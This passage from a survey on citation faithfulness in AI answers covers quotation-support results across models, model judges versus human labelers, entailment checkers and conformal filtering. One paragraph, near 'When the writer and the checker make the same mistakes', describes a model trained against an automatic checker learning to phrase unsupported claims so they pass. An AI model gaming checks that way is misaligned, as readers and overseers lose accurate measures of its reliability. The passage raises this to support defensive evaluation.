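| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

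For the top seven models, nearly all of the loss comes at the last step, which checks whether the quotation supports the claim. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost level before that step, so a buyer who tested only for exact quotations would rate them about the same. Of Opus 5's 658 claims, 645 had an exact quotation. The quotations fully supported 244 of these claims, partly supported 399 and did not support the other two, though none contradicted the claim.

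Many claims from the two small models at the bottom fail at an earlier step of the test, partly because of where the models place citations. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and the test credits a citation only to the claim just before it. If a citation could cover the five claims before it, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's claims with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%.

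These percentages come from a single run. In two further runs, Opus 5 fully supported 43.4% and 43.2% of its claims, and GPT-5.4 fully supported 81.3% and 78.5%. The first run therefore gave each model its lowest score of the three, and the gap between the models stayed near 40 points.

### Four kinds of shortfall

When a quotation did not fully support a claim, the judge also recorded why, using four categories. In one of Opus 5's answers, the claim was that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start, so the starting time is an unsupported addition. The table's other three rows are invented variations on the same advice. The last column gives each category's share of the 3,145 shortfalls across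 all 14 models.

| Shortfall | Quotation | Claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Aspirin, 81 mg a day, reduces the risk. | Take 81 mg a day, starting at 12 weeks. | 86.6% |
| Inflated strength | Doctors may consider aspirin. | Doctors should prescribe aspirin. | 9.3% |
| Inflated scope | Women at high risk should take aspirin. | All pregnant women should take aspirin. | 3.7% |
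| Association turned into cause | Women who took aspirin had preeclampsia less often. | Aspirin prevents preeclampsia. | 0.4% |

An unsupported addition may be true, and another quotation could support it. In the other three cases, the claim is stronger than the quotation on the same point, so the usual fix is to weaken the claim.

Models may overgeneralize more often than the low share for inflated scope suggests. The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotation, and its instructions allowed this category only if the quotation itself stated the narrower group. If the quotation is cut to "attacks fell by 18% on the drug", for example, the judge has no sign of a limit and may well rate the broad asthma claim as fully supported.

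Long claims contain more details and so need more evidence, and Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4. More than half of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But Opus 5 also did worse at every length:

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

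GPT-5.4 fully supported 77% of its quoted claims, while Opus 5 fully supported 38%. Claim length explains about 7 of those 39 points, because Opus 5 would have reached about 45% if it had written the same mix of claim lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its own rate at each length. The amount of quoted text does not explain the rest. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both quoted about 1.2 characters for each character of claim, yet Gemini's rate of full support was twice as high. The difference must come largely from which passages the models chose to quote for which details.

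### How well the judge agreed with people

These results depend on a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave each verdict by majority over three attempts. To validate it, two of the study's authors labeled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with each author about as well as the authors agreed with each other. It matched their labels on 91.4% and 88.6% of the claims, and the two authors matched each other on 91.4%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and each author, and 0.85 between the two authors.

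When the two people disagreed with the judge, they were mostly more lenient. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partly supported, one person considered four fully supported and the other five. If people upgraded Opus 5's partly supported claims at the same rate, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37.1% to about 46%, still far below GPT-5.4's.

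Zhang and colleagues also repeated the grading with two other judges. Among claims with an exact quotation, the three judges rated 37.8%, 38.9% and 29.6% of Opus 5's as fully supported, and 76.9%, 76.3% and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's. Grok 4.3, the strictest judge, gave both models lower rates, but the gap between them remained. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

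### Missing quotations or invented claims?

When a claim isn't fully supported by its quotations, the model may have made something up, or it may have read supporting evidence and failed to quote it. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took the claims that were supported except for an addition, and had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the guideline sections the model had read for passages that supported the whole claim. DeepSeek had to copy out the passages, and a program checked that they appeared in the text.

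For Opus 5, the search succeeded for 316 of 345 such claims. Adding them to the 244 already supported gives 560 of 658, or 85.1%. GPT-5.4 rises from 75.6% to 92.7%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 38 points to 8. The remaining 98 claims from Opus 5 break down as follows:

| Why the claim still lacks full support | Number | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim overstates the quotation | 54 | 8.2% |
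| The search found no evidence for the addition | 29 | 4.4% |
| The claim has no exact quotation | 13 | 2.0% |
| The quotation supports no part of the claim | 2 | 0.3% |

On these numbers, the usual failure is a missing quotation, and at most a small share of the claims contain invented details. However, the same model that judged the original quotations also ran the search. The program confirmed only that each passage was real, and nobody checked by hand whether the passages supported the claims. A model asked to find support may also be too ready to report it. Still, if one in five of the 316 successes were wrong, about 75% of Opus 5's claims would have support in the text, twice the original figure.

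The search also shows only that the evidence was available. The model might have written "starting at 12 weeks" from memory and happened to agree with the guideline. The result does not carry over to questions that the documents do not answer, because Zhang and colleagues wrote every question from a guideline passage. They call this a near-best case for the models.

But a missing quotation is still a failure for the reader. Someone who sees only the aspirin claim and its quotation has to open the guideline to confirm the starting week, and exact quotations are supposed to save that effort.

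### Asking for enough evidence

Part of the problem was that the prompt asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", and a model that obeys may leave out evidence. Zhang and colleagues reran the test with one instruction changed to require that the quotation support every point of the claim. Quotations became 27% longer on average. Among claims with an exact quotation, the rate of full support rose for every model, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The table compares the effect on all claims with the result of the search.

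| Model | Original prompt | Stricter prompt | Original prompt, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.3% | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 54.0% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 45.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.2% | 8.3% | 29.3% |

Opus 5 gained about 13 points over its average of 41.2% across three runs of the original prompt, which is the fairer comparison. GPT-4.1-mini got worse overall because it cited fewer of its claims. Adding one sentence to a prompt is easy, but it closed well under half of the gap between what Opus 5 quoted and what the search could find. A developer could also add the search as a second step, or have the model split long claims so that each needs less evidence.

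Longer units of citation may help too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided long documents into numbered blocks of one to 32 sentences and had four open models cite the blocks by number. They compared block sizes only on claims that cited similar amounts of text. The models usually cited best with blocks of four to eight sentences. Among claims that cited four to seven sentences in total, Llama 3.3 70B's combined score for citation precision and recall was 0.51 with single sentences and 0.69 with four-sentence blocks. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

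In one example, answering a question required knowing how Alberic III was related to someone else. With single-sentence blocks, the model cited the sentence that named him but not the ones that gave the relationship. A paragraph-sized block contained both his name and the relationship.

Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because a four-sentence block counts as relevant if any one of its sentences is. The claims that a model backs with four separate sentences may also be harder than those it backs with one paragraph. But the pattern is consistent with the clinical test, where the model often quoted the right place but ended the quotation too soon. Longer passages take readers more time to check, so a designer might highlight the key sentence and show the sentences around it.

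### Exact quotations beside wrong readings

Some claims need more than a longer quotation to support them. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools the 102 articles from a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. For each article, the tools had to supply a quotation with its page number and record what role the term played in the article. According to the published review, 18 of the articles discussed the plume in substance and 84 mentioned it only in passing.

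| Tool | Exact quotations | Passing mentions misread as substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 of 100 | 66 of 84 (79%) |
| Claude Code | 101 of 101 | 34 of 84 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | 94 of 101 | 65 of 84 (77%) |

Codex quoted perfectly but misread most of the passing mentions. The test scored quotations and classifications separately, so it does not measure how often the quotations supported the claims. It also covers one topic, with one run per tool, and treats the published review as correct. But it shows that exact quotation is weak evidence that a tool has understood an article. A sentence containing "Spanish plume" proves that the article uses the phrase, but readers need the rest of the article to tell whether its argument depends on the term.

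The tools also wrote essays synthesizing the articles. NotebookLM's contained only two direct quotations, and both had errors. It attributed one to a 2024 article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript and does not appear in the article. A check that searched all available text for the sentence would have passed it, so the program has to search the cited document itself. All three tools also overstated how far the articles agreed, despite an instruction in the prompt not to report a consensus that the sources did not demonstrate. A quotation from a single article cannot support a claim that several articles agree.

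Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such differences visible in *GenProve* with a system that labels each piece of evidence to show whether the answer quotes it, condenses it or draws an inference from it. They tested 14 models on this task and found that they quoted well but did much worse when the claim had to be inferred from the source. In the asthma answer, a reader could quickly check a sentence labeled as a quotation and would know to check one labeled as an inference more carefully.

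## Checking support automatically

A person can check roughly 15 citations an hour, at about a dollar each, according to an estimate in *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024). A system that writes thousands of answers a day therefore needs a program to do most of the checking. These programs can compare systems and flag suspicious claims, but their error rates vary so much with the kind of text that an operator has to measure them on the system's own answers.

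### Five steps and how each can fail

| Step | What the program does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Breaks the answer into claims | "In adults with mild asthma, the drug cut attacks by 18% and improved sleep" becomes two claims, and neither mentions mild asthma. |
| Restore context | Replaces words such as "it" with what they refer to | After a sentence comparing the drug with an inhaler, "It cut attacks by 18%" becomes "The inhaler cut attacks by 18%." |
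| Pair | Finds the text that each claim cites | The price of 40 dollars has no citation, but the program gives it the trial report cited in the next sentence. |
| Judge | Decides whether the text supports the claim | The checker accepts "The drug cuts asthma attacks by 18%" because the figure matches. |
| Combine | Turns the verdicts into a score | Nine correct details about the trial and one false claim that the drug is safe in pregnancy score 90%. |

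Some programs split text only at the ends of sentences, but a sentence that makes two claims then gets only one verdict. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) splits text this way with an ordinary parser, which takes little compute and always gives the same result. The parser also applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Models often put one citation after several sentences, but this rule can produce the pairing error in the table.

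Statements are often hard to check without their context. In an example from *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a checker that takes one sentence at a time has to judge "It establishes the concept of inertia" without knowing what "it" is. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had a model read statements from 14 public test sets without their documents, and discarded the roughly 42% that the model rated ambiguous or impossible to verify on their own.

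The pairing step also has to provide enough of the source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* warns that cutting each passage to a fixed length makes the unsupported rate look several times higher than it is. Software can also lose evidence unnoticed. Ozturk and Aydiner found that theirs had dropped the relevant text from the model's input in 118 of 221 selected cases. After a repair, the text was present in all 221.

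In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave a sentence 1 point if the cited passage fully supported it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision divides the total points by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. To save money, they judged only the first passage each sentence cited.

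In the four-sentence asthma answer, the opening sentence would get 1 point and the claim about children would get 0. The sentence about Denmark needs documents B and C, but the judge would be given only B and might score it 0.5. Precision would be 1.5 out of 3, or 50%, and recall would be 1.5 out of 4, or 37.5%. ALCE gave the same answer 60% for precision and 50% for recall, because it checks each sentence against all of its cited passages together.

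### Entailment checkers and model judges

Developers train an entailment checker on pairs of texts labeled by whether one implies the other. It outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the cut-off. Many checkers can run on a single graphics processor. One version of MiniCheck, a widely used checker, has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 35,000 examples.

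A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to check whether a passage supports a claim. Thakur and colleagues gave their judge the claim and the passage, suggested the "according to" test from AIS, and asked for one of three verdicts. A model judge needs no special training and can explain its verdicts, but it costs much more to run.

*AttributionBench* shows how well both approaches worked in early 2024. Li and colleagues combined seven datasets in which people had judged whether evidence supported a claim. GPT-3.5 with extra training for the task reached a macro-F1 of about 80%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker cannot do well by accepting everything. Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5 without the extra training. In about 66% of them, the model missed a detail or a necessary inference. In another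 26.8%, the human judges had seen the whole web page, but the model had seen only an extract.

Newer models have scored higher, though on different data. In 2025 tests by Seo and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7% with nine worked examples in its prompt, while MiniCheck scored 81.2%. MiniCheck was close to o1 on ordinary documents (82.0% against 85.4%) but much worse on CoverBench, which requires more complex reasoning (59.3% against 75.1%). Small checkers can improve at this kind of reasoning. Another small model's CoverBench score rose from 58.5% to 66.0% when its training included an additional 25,200 synthetic examples that combine several documents.

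Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, used four of the datasets in *AttributionBench*. They measured how often a method gives a random supported claim a higher score than a random unsupported one, so a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. BERTScore, one of the methods in the table, compares the meanings of individual words.

| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | General entailment model | MiniCheck |
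|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA (expert questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The general entailment model was the best method on short claims but close to guessing on LFQA, where even counting shared words worked much better. MiniCheck was the most consistent, but no method in the table did well on ExpertQA. Choosing the method with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth would have given a score that was, on average, 0.17 below that of the best method on the fourth.

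Ding and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on a sample of 480 claims. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets, so it avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the claims.

Operators may not need an expensive model to judge citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight model judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report with planted errors. One planted error was the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, when the cited textbook describes it as infinite. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the eight judges' F1 scores for recognizing supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error.

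However, models with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in the errors they make. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.67, rejected 18% of the supported claims, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 14% of the unsupported ones. GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.65, rejected 47% of the supported claims and accepted only about 2% of the unsupported ones. An operator who wants to block unsupported claims would prefer GPT-OSS-120B, but it would also remove nearly half of the supported ones.

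### Comparing judges with people

Thakur and colleagues compared human and model judgments of support at TREC, a series of evaluations organized by the US standards agency NIST. They used answers from 45 systems on 36 topics. When NIST's assessors worked from scratch, they agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 sentences. On other topics, where the assessors could see GPT-4o's verdict first, agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the verdicts may have helped the assessors notice evidence, or the assessors may simply have deferred to the model.

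GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. It found no support for 18% of sentences, while assessors working from scratch found none for 35%. The two still ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79, so a judge can be good enough to compare systems even if assessors dispute many of its individual verdicts.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Assessors had missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", or labelled a passage as partial support when it only had a similar theme. The sample contained only disagreements, so it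 excludes any errors that GPT-4o and the assessors shared.

These results do not carry over to other kinds of judgment. In the following year's track, the best automated judgments of whether a document was relevant to a question matched human judgments only 30% to 34% of the time, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard. Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in their collection of 1,749 examples. Four models judged every example, and people reviewed 344 in which a model had disagreed with the label and given a sound explanation. They found that 6.7% of all the examples had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. They sorted the ambiguous ones into four main types, shown here with invented asthma examples:

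| Type of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The claim is about adults, and the source hints at their age without stating it. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The claim is that the drug "works well", and the source reports an 18% drop. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The claim uses the drug's brand name and the source its chemical name. |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The claim is 18% and the source has 17.9%. |

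Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine checkers. Small differences on a leaderboard are therefore a weak basis for choosing a checker. The cleaning may also have favored large models, because people reviewed only the labels that at least one of four large models had disputed. Wrong labels that all four agreed with stayed in.

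### The case against yes/no entailment

*CiteEval* argues that a yes/no test of support is a poor measure of citation quality, for three reasons. The test ignores better sources the system could have cited. If an answer about inertia cites a science-fiction script that happens to explain it correctly, the citation passes even when a physics book was available. The test also penalizes sentences that need no citation, such as one that repeats the question. And it cannot treat a redundant citation as a smaller fault than a misleading one.

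Xu and colleagues therefore give their judge the question, the whole answer and all the retrieved passages. The judge decides which sentences need citations, lists changes that would improve the citations, and rates each sentence from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for a standard entailment checker. Much of that gap came from using a stronger model, since GPT-4o reached 0.61 when it judged only support. The human raters also followed *CiteEval*'s own guidelines, which gave its method an advantage.

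*CiteEval* has a serious drawback for someone trying to prevent hallucination. It exempts sentences that the model wrote entirely from its own knowledge, because none of the retrieved passages could support them, so the invented price of 40 dollars would not be scored. A rating of 2 also does not show whether the source fails to support the claim or is merely less reputable than another. It is safer to record support separately and exempt only sentences that make no new factual claim.

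### What a checker's errors do to the totals

Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flags are wrong. Of the 830 claims that pass, 20, or 2.4%, are unsupported. An operator who deletes every flagged claim removes most of the unsupported ones but also loses 90 supported ones.

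The share of flagged claims, 17%, is much higher than the true unsupported rate of 10%. If the checker catches a share $s$ of unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share $f$ of supported ones, the flagged share $a$ depends on the true rate $p$:

$$a = p\,s + (1 - p)\,f \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{a - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.17 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.10$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The correction is sensitive to small errors in $f$. If $f$ were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the estimate would fall to 7.4%, and if it were 0.08, the estimate would rise to 12.5%.

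Automatic checkers can disagree substantially about whether a source supports a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* applied five checkers to the same answers and got unsupported rates from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the checkers also judged the same 300 cited sentences. When one flagged a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time.

Error rates from a public test set may not fix this. The strictest of the five checkers wrongly rejected 75% of supported claims in a human-labeled set of scientific claims, but it flagged about 14% to 18% of citations in the systems' answers. With $f = 0.75$, the formula gives a negative rate, so the checker must have wrongly rejected a far smaller share of supported claims in the real answers than in the test set. To use the formula, an operator needs people to label a sample of the system's own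 claims.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the checker catches 80% of the errors this particular writer makes. It may catch fewer if it tends to make the same mistakes. A model that omits "in adults with mild asthma" because it treats the phrase as unimportant may also overlook the omission when it checks the answer. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* raised this concern in 2023, after using GPT-4 to judge answers from a search engine that also ran on GPT-4.

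Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 judge the same 160 claims. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between each model and people. Some of the human labels were probably wrong, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right.

Planted errors can also make a checker look better than it is, because the errors a capable model makes by accident may be harder to notice. In the test by Leung and colleagues, the judges rejected at least 86% of the claims for every type of planted error.

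A language model trained against an automatic checker learns to avoid only the errors the checker catches. Leung and colleagues point out that training with a lenient checker teaches the model to exploit that leniency, while training with a strict one may teach it to hedge or cite less.

The table compares the original calculation with two invented cases. In the middle row, the checker catches only half the errors. In the last row, training has cut unsupported claims to 40, but the checker misses 30 of them because the writer has learned to phrase them in ways that pass.

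| Case | Unsupported | Caught | Unsupported among passed claims | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors like those in the checker's test | 100 | 80 | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 10% |
| Writer and checker share mistakes | 100 | 50 | 50 of 860 (5.8%) | 5.7% |
| Writer trained against the checker | 40 | 10 | 30 of 894 (3.4%) | 0.9% |

In both new cases, more of the passed claims are unsupported than in the original case, yet the formula gives a lower rate. In the last case, training has made the system better overall, but the estimate of 0.9% is far below the true rate of 4%. An operator can detect this underestimate by having people check a random sample of the claims that passed, as in the cardiology study. Keeping a second checker that isn't used in training also helps.

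### When a plain text match is better

To check whether a quotation, title, identifier or copied figure appears in a source, a program should compare the characters. The comparison takes very little compute, gives the same result every time, and isn't subject to a language model's errors. If an answer attributes a fall of 28% to the asthma report but "28%" is missing from it, a text search will show that immediately, whereas a model judge might overlook the wrong digit.

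The program has to match whole words and numbers within the cited document. A loose search for "18" would also match "2018". Ozturk and Aydiner had to stop relying on some of their results after finding that their scorer, which looked for one piece of text inside another, accepted false matches. But a strict search wrongly rejects figures that the model calculated correctly, such as the total running time of three films.

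Text matching is also good at finding the passage that a claim should have cited. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, a standard keyword search ranked the right passage first for 69% of 1,375 questions, compared with 58% for a trained checker with 3 billion parameters.

But a passage can share many words with a claim without supporting it. In the same study, claims shared almost as many words with passages that refuted them as with passages that supported them. For example, "Attacks fell by 18%" and "attacks rose by 18%" differ by only one word. The study therefore uses the keyword search only to propose a passage, and the trained checker decides whether it supports the claim.

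## Removing doubtful claims to meet a stated error rate

An operator who deletes every claim a checker flags still doesn't know how many answers contain an error. Conformal filtering deletes claims that score below a cut-off, which is set using labelled examples so that the share of answers with any error stays below a chosen limit. It works with any scoring method, but an inaccurate one makes it delete many correct claims.

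### Setting the cut-off

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that limits how often predictions fail without assuming anything about how the model works. Their system splits an answer into claims, scores how likely each one is to be correct, and deletes those that score below a cutoff. The cutoff is based on answers to a set of calibration questions, in which people have labeled every claim.

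Suppose the answer to one calibration question contains five claims:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |

The highest-scoring wrong claim scored 0.62. If the system keeps only claims that score above the cut-off, 0.62 is therefore the lowest cut-off that removes every wrong claim. That cut-off also removes the correct claim that scored 0.50. An answer with no wrong claims gets a cut-off of 0, which removes nothing.

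The operator does this for all $n$ calibration questions, sorts the cut-offs from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of answers that may contain an error, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$. Suppose eight of the 19 answers have a cut-off of 0 and the others have these:

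0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.57, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81, 0.93

The 18th smallest is 0.81. In the four-sentence answer about the asthma drug, the trial result might score 0.96, the head office in Denmark 0.88, the claim about children 0.74 and the price 0.35. The system keeps the trial result and the head office, which score above 0.81, and deletes the other two.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the system would use the 19th cut-off, 0.93, and would also delete the claim about the head office, although the documents support it. For any smaller $\alpha$, $k$ would be 20, and the system would have to delete everything because there are only 19 cut-offs. To promise that 99% of answers are free of errors, an operator needs at least 99 labelled questions.

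### Why interchangeable questions are enough

The guarantee depends on one assumption, that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable. This means that shuffling them would not change the probability of any outcome. The assumption holds, for example, if they are all random draws from the same stream of questions.

The new answer also has a cut-off of its own, the lowest one that would remove all its wrong claims, although nobody knows it. Line it up with the 19 known ones. Because the questions are interchangeable, the new cut-off is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. A wrong claim survives only if the new cut-off is larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19, which puts it in position 19 or 20. The chance of this is 2 in 20, or 10%. In general, if no cut-offs tie,

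$$P(\text{every surviving claim is correct}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Ties can only raise this probability. The argument holds however good or bad the scores are, so even random scores would meet the target, though by deleting nearly every claim.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. An operator normally calibrates only once, so the rate they get may differ from 90%. With 19 independent calibration questions, about 8% of calibration sets give a cut-off whose true success rate is below 80%. With 999, the rate will usually be within two percentage points of 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 questions at a time and found that the success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because they tested on only 25 others.

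### What the 90% refers to

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a 90% target is the probability that a filtered answer contains only supported claims, not the share of its claims that must be supported. *CiteGuard*, a 2026 system, offers a weaker guarantee by limiting the share of false claims among those it accepts. At $\alpha = 0.10$, it reduced this share from about 30% to below 10% while keeping 86% to 92% of the supported claims. This is a good result per claim, but many long answers could still contain a false one.

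"Correct" means that the labeller judged the reference text to support the claim, even if the reference is wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, and counted subjective statements as correct. Larger studies use a model instead. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-nano, which agreed with one graduate student on 76.5% of 200 claims and with another on 77.0%. The students agreed with each other on 73.0%. A person checking the filtered answers could therefore find an error rate quite different from the stated one.

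After the filter, a language model usually rewrites the surviving claims as prose, and the guarantee still holds only if the rewrite neither adds nor drops anything. Deletion can also change what the remaining claims convey. If the filter removes "The trial covered adults with mild asthma" and keeps "Attacks fell by 18% on the drug", the reader gets a broader claim than the original answer made. An operator can reduce this risk by having the step that splits the answer into claims keep such limits in the claims they apply to.

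### Empty answers count as successes

An answer that has lost all its claims contains no errors, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, filtering GPT-4's short biographies raised the share without an error from under a third to about 80%, while removing about half of the claims. The system scored each claim by having GPT-4 write five more answers and counting how many agreed with it. For one Colombian athlete, the filter deleted every claim, and the system replied that it was uncertain about the details.

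Systems with retrieved documents can use those documents for the score. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, introduced such a method, called Conformal-RAG. It scores a claim $c$ by

$$R(c) = \max_d \; \text{sim}(q, d) \times \text{sim}(c, d)$$

where $q$ is the question, $d$ runs over the retrieved passages, and sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A claim scores well if it resembles a passage that closely matches the question. But a wrong claim can resemble a passage too, and if wrong claims score highly, calibration has to set a high cut-off that also removes many good ones.

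Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, used a version of this score in a system that decides whether to search again. They tested it on 60 questions from each of three datasets, repeatedly using half for calibration and half for testing. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

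| Target | Answers with any claims left | Of these, fully supported | Fully supported, counting empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

At the 95% target, the system does better than its stated error rate, mostly because it removes every claim from most answers. The share of questions that receive an answer with an unsupported claim falls from about 35% to 2%, but the share that receive a fully supported answer also falls, from 65% to 15%. Readers see only the answers that still contain claims, and about 11% of those include an unsupported one, more than twice the stated 5%.

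The small calibration set made this worse. With 30 questions and a 95% target, $k$ is 30, so the system uses the highest cut-off, and a single high-scoring wrong claim can set it. The filter did less damage on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where 51.2% of answers kept at least one claim at the same target and 95.6% of those were fully supported.

Chen and colleagues propose measures that do not reward empty answers. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 36 of the remaining 40 contain no errors. Suppose also that 80 of the original answers contained enough correct information to answer the question, and 28 still do after filtering.

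| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Answers without an error, including empty ones | 96% |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 40% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers without an error | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information left | 28% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among answers that had enough before filtering | 28 of 80, or 35% |

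The last measure separates the harm the filter causes from the failures of the model that wrote the answer, since a filter can't add missing information. Sufficient correctness matters even for non-empty answers, because a filter could delete the one claim that answers the question and leave five correct background facts.

Chen and colleagues used these measures on Wikipedia biographies of 601 people, about 1,000 mathematics problems and about 1,000 search-engine questions. They tested 13 open models, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. At strict targets, the filtered answers were still often empty or uninformative. Missing documents do not explain the empty answers, because every model received a reference text meant to contain what it needed. On the biographies, filtering at strict targets kept few of the correct claims with every type of score they compared.

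### Choosing a score

A better scoring method removes fewer correct claims to meet the same guaranteed error rate. Chen and colleagues compared small entailment checkers with language models prompted to rate each claim. On the biographies, a checker with 184 million parameters that read the whole reference text did as well as the much larger models or better. On the mathematics problems, the language models kept more of the correct claims. Larger language models were not reliably better at rating claims, as a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as one with 32 billion.

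Their abstract puts the checkers' saving in computation at more than 100 times. Their own estimates for a text of 2,000 tokens give a smaller figure for a single rating:

| Scorer | Operations | Compared with the small checker |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (small entailment checker) | $4.9 \times 10^{11}$ | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $1.44 \times 10^{13}$ | 29 times |
| Qwen3-8B | $3.28 \times 10^{13}$ | 67 times |

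The ratio would exceed 100 if the language model rated each claim five times and averaged the results, as it did in several of the experiments. Averaging, asking for a number instead of true or false, and giving the scorer the reference text all improved the scores. Asking the model to reason step by step did not reliably help.

### When the answers change

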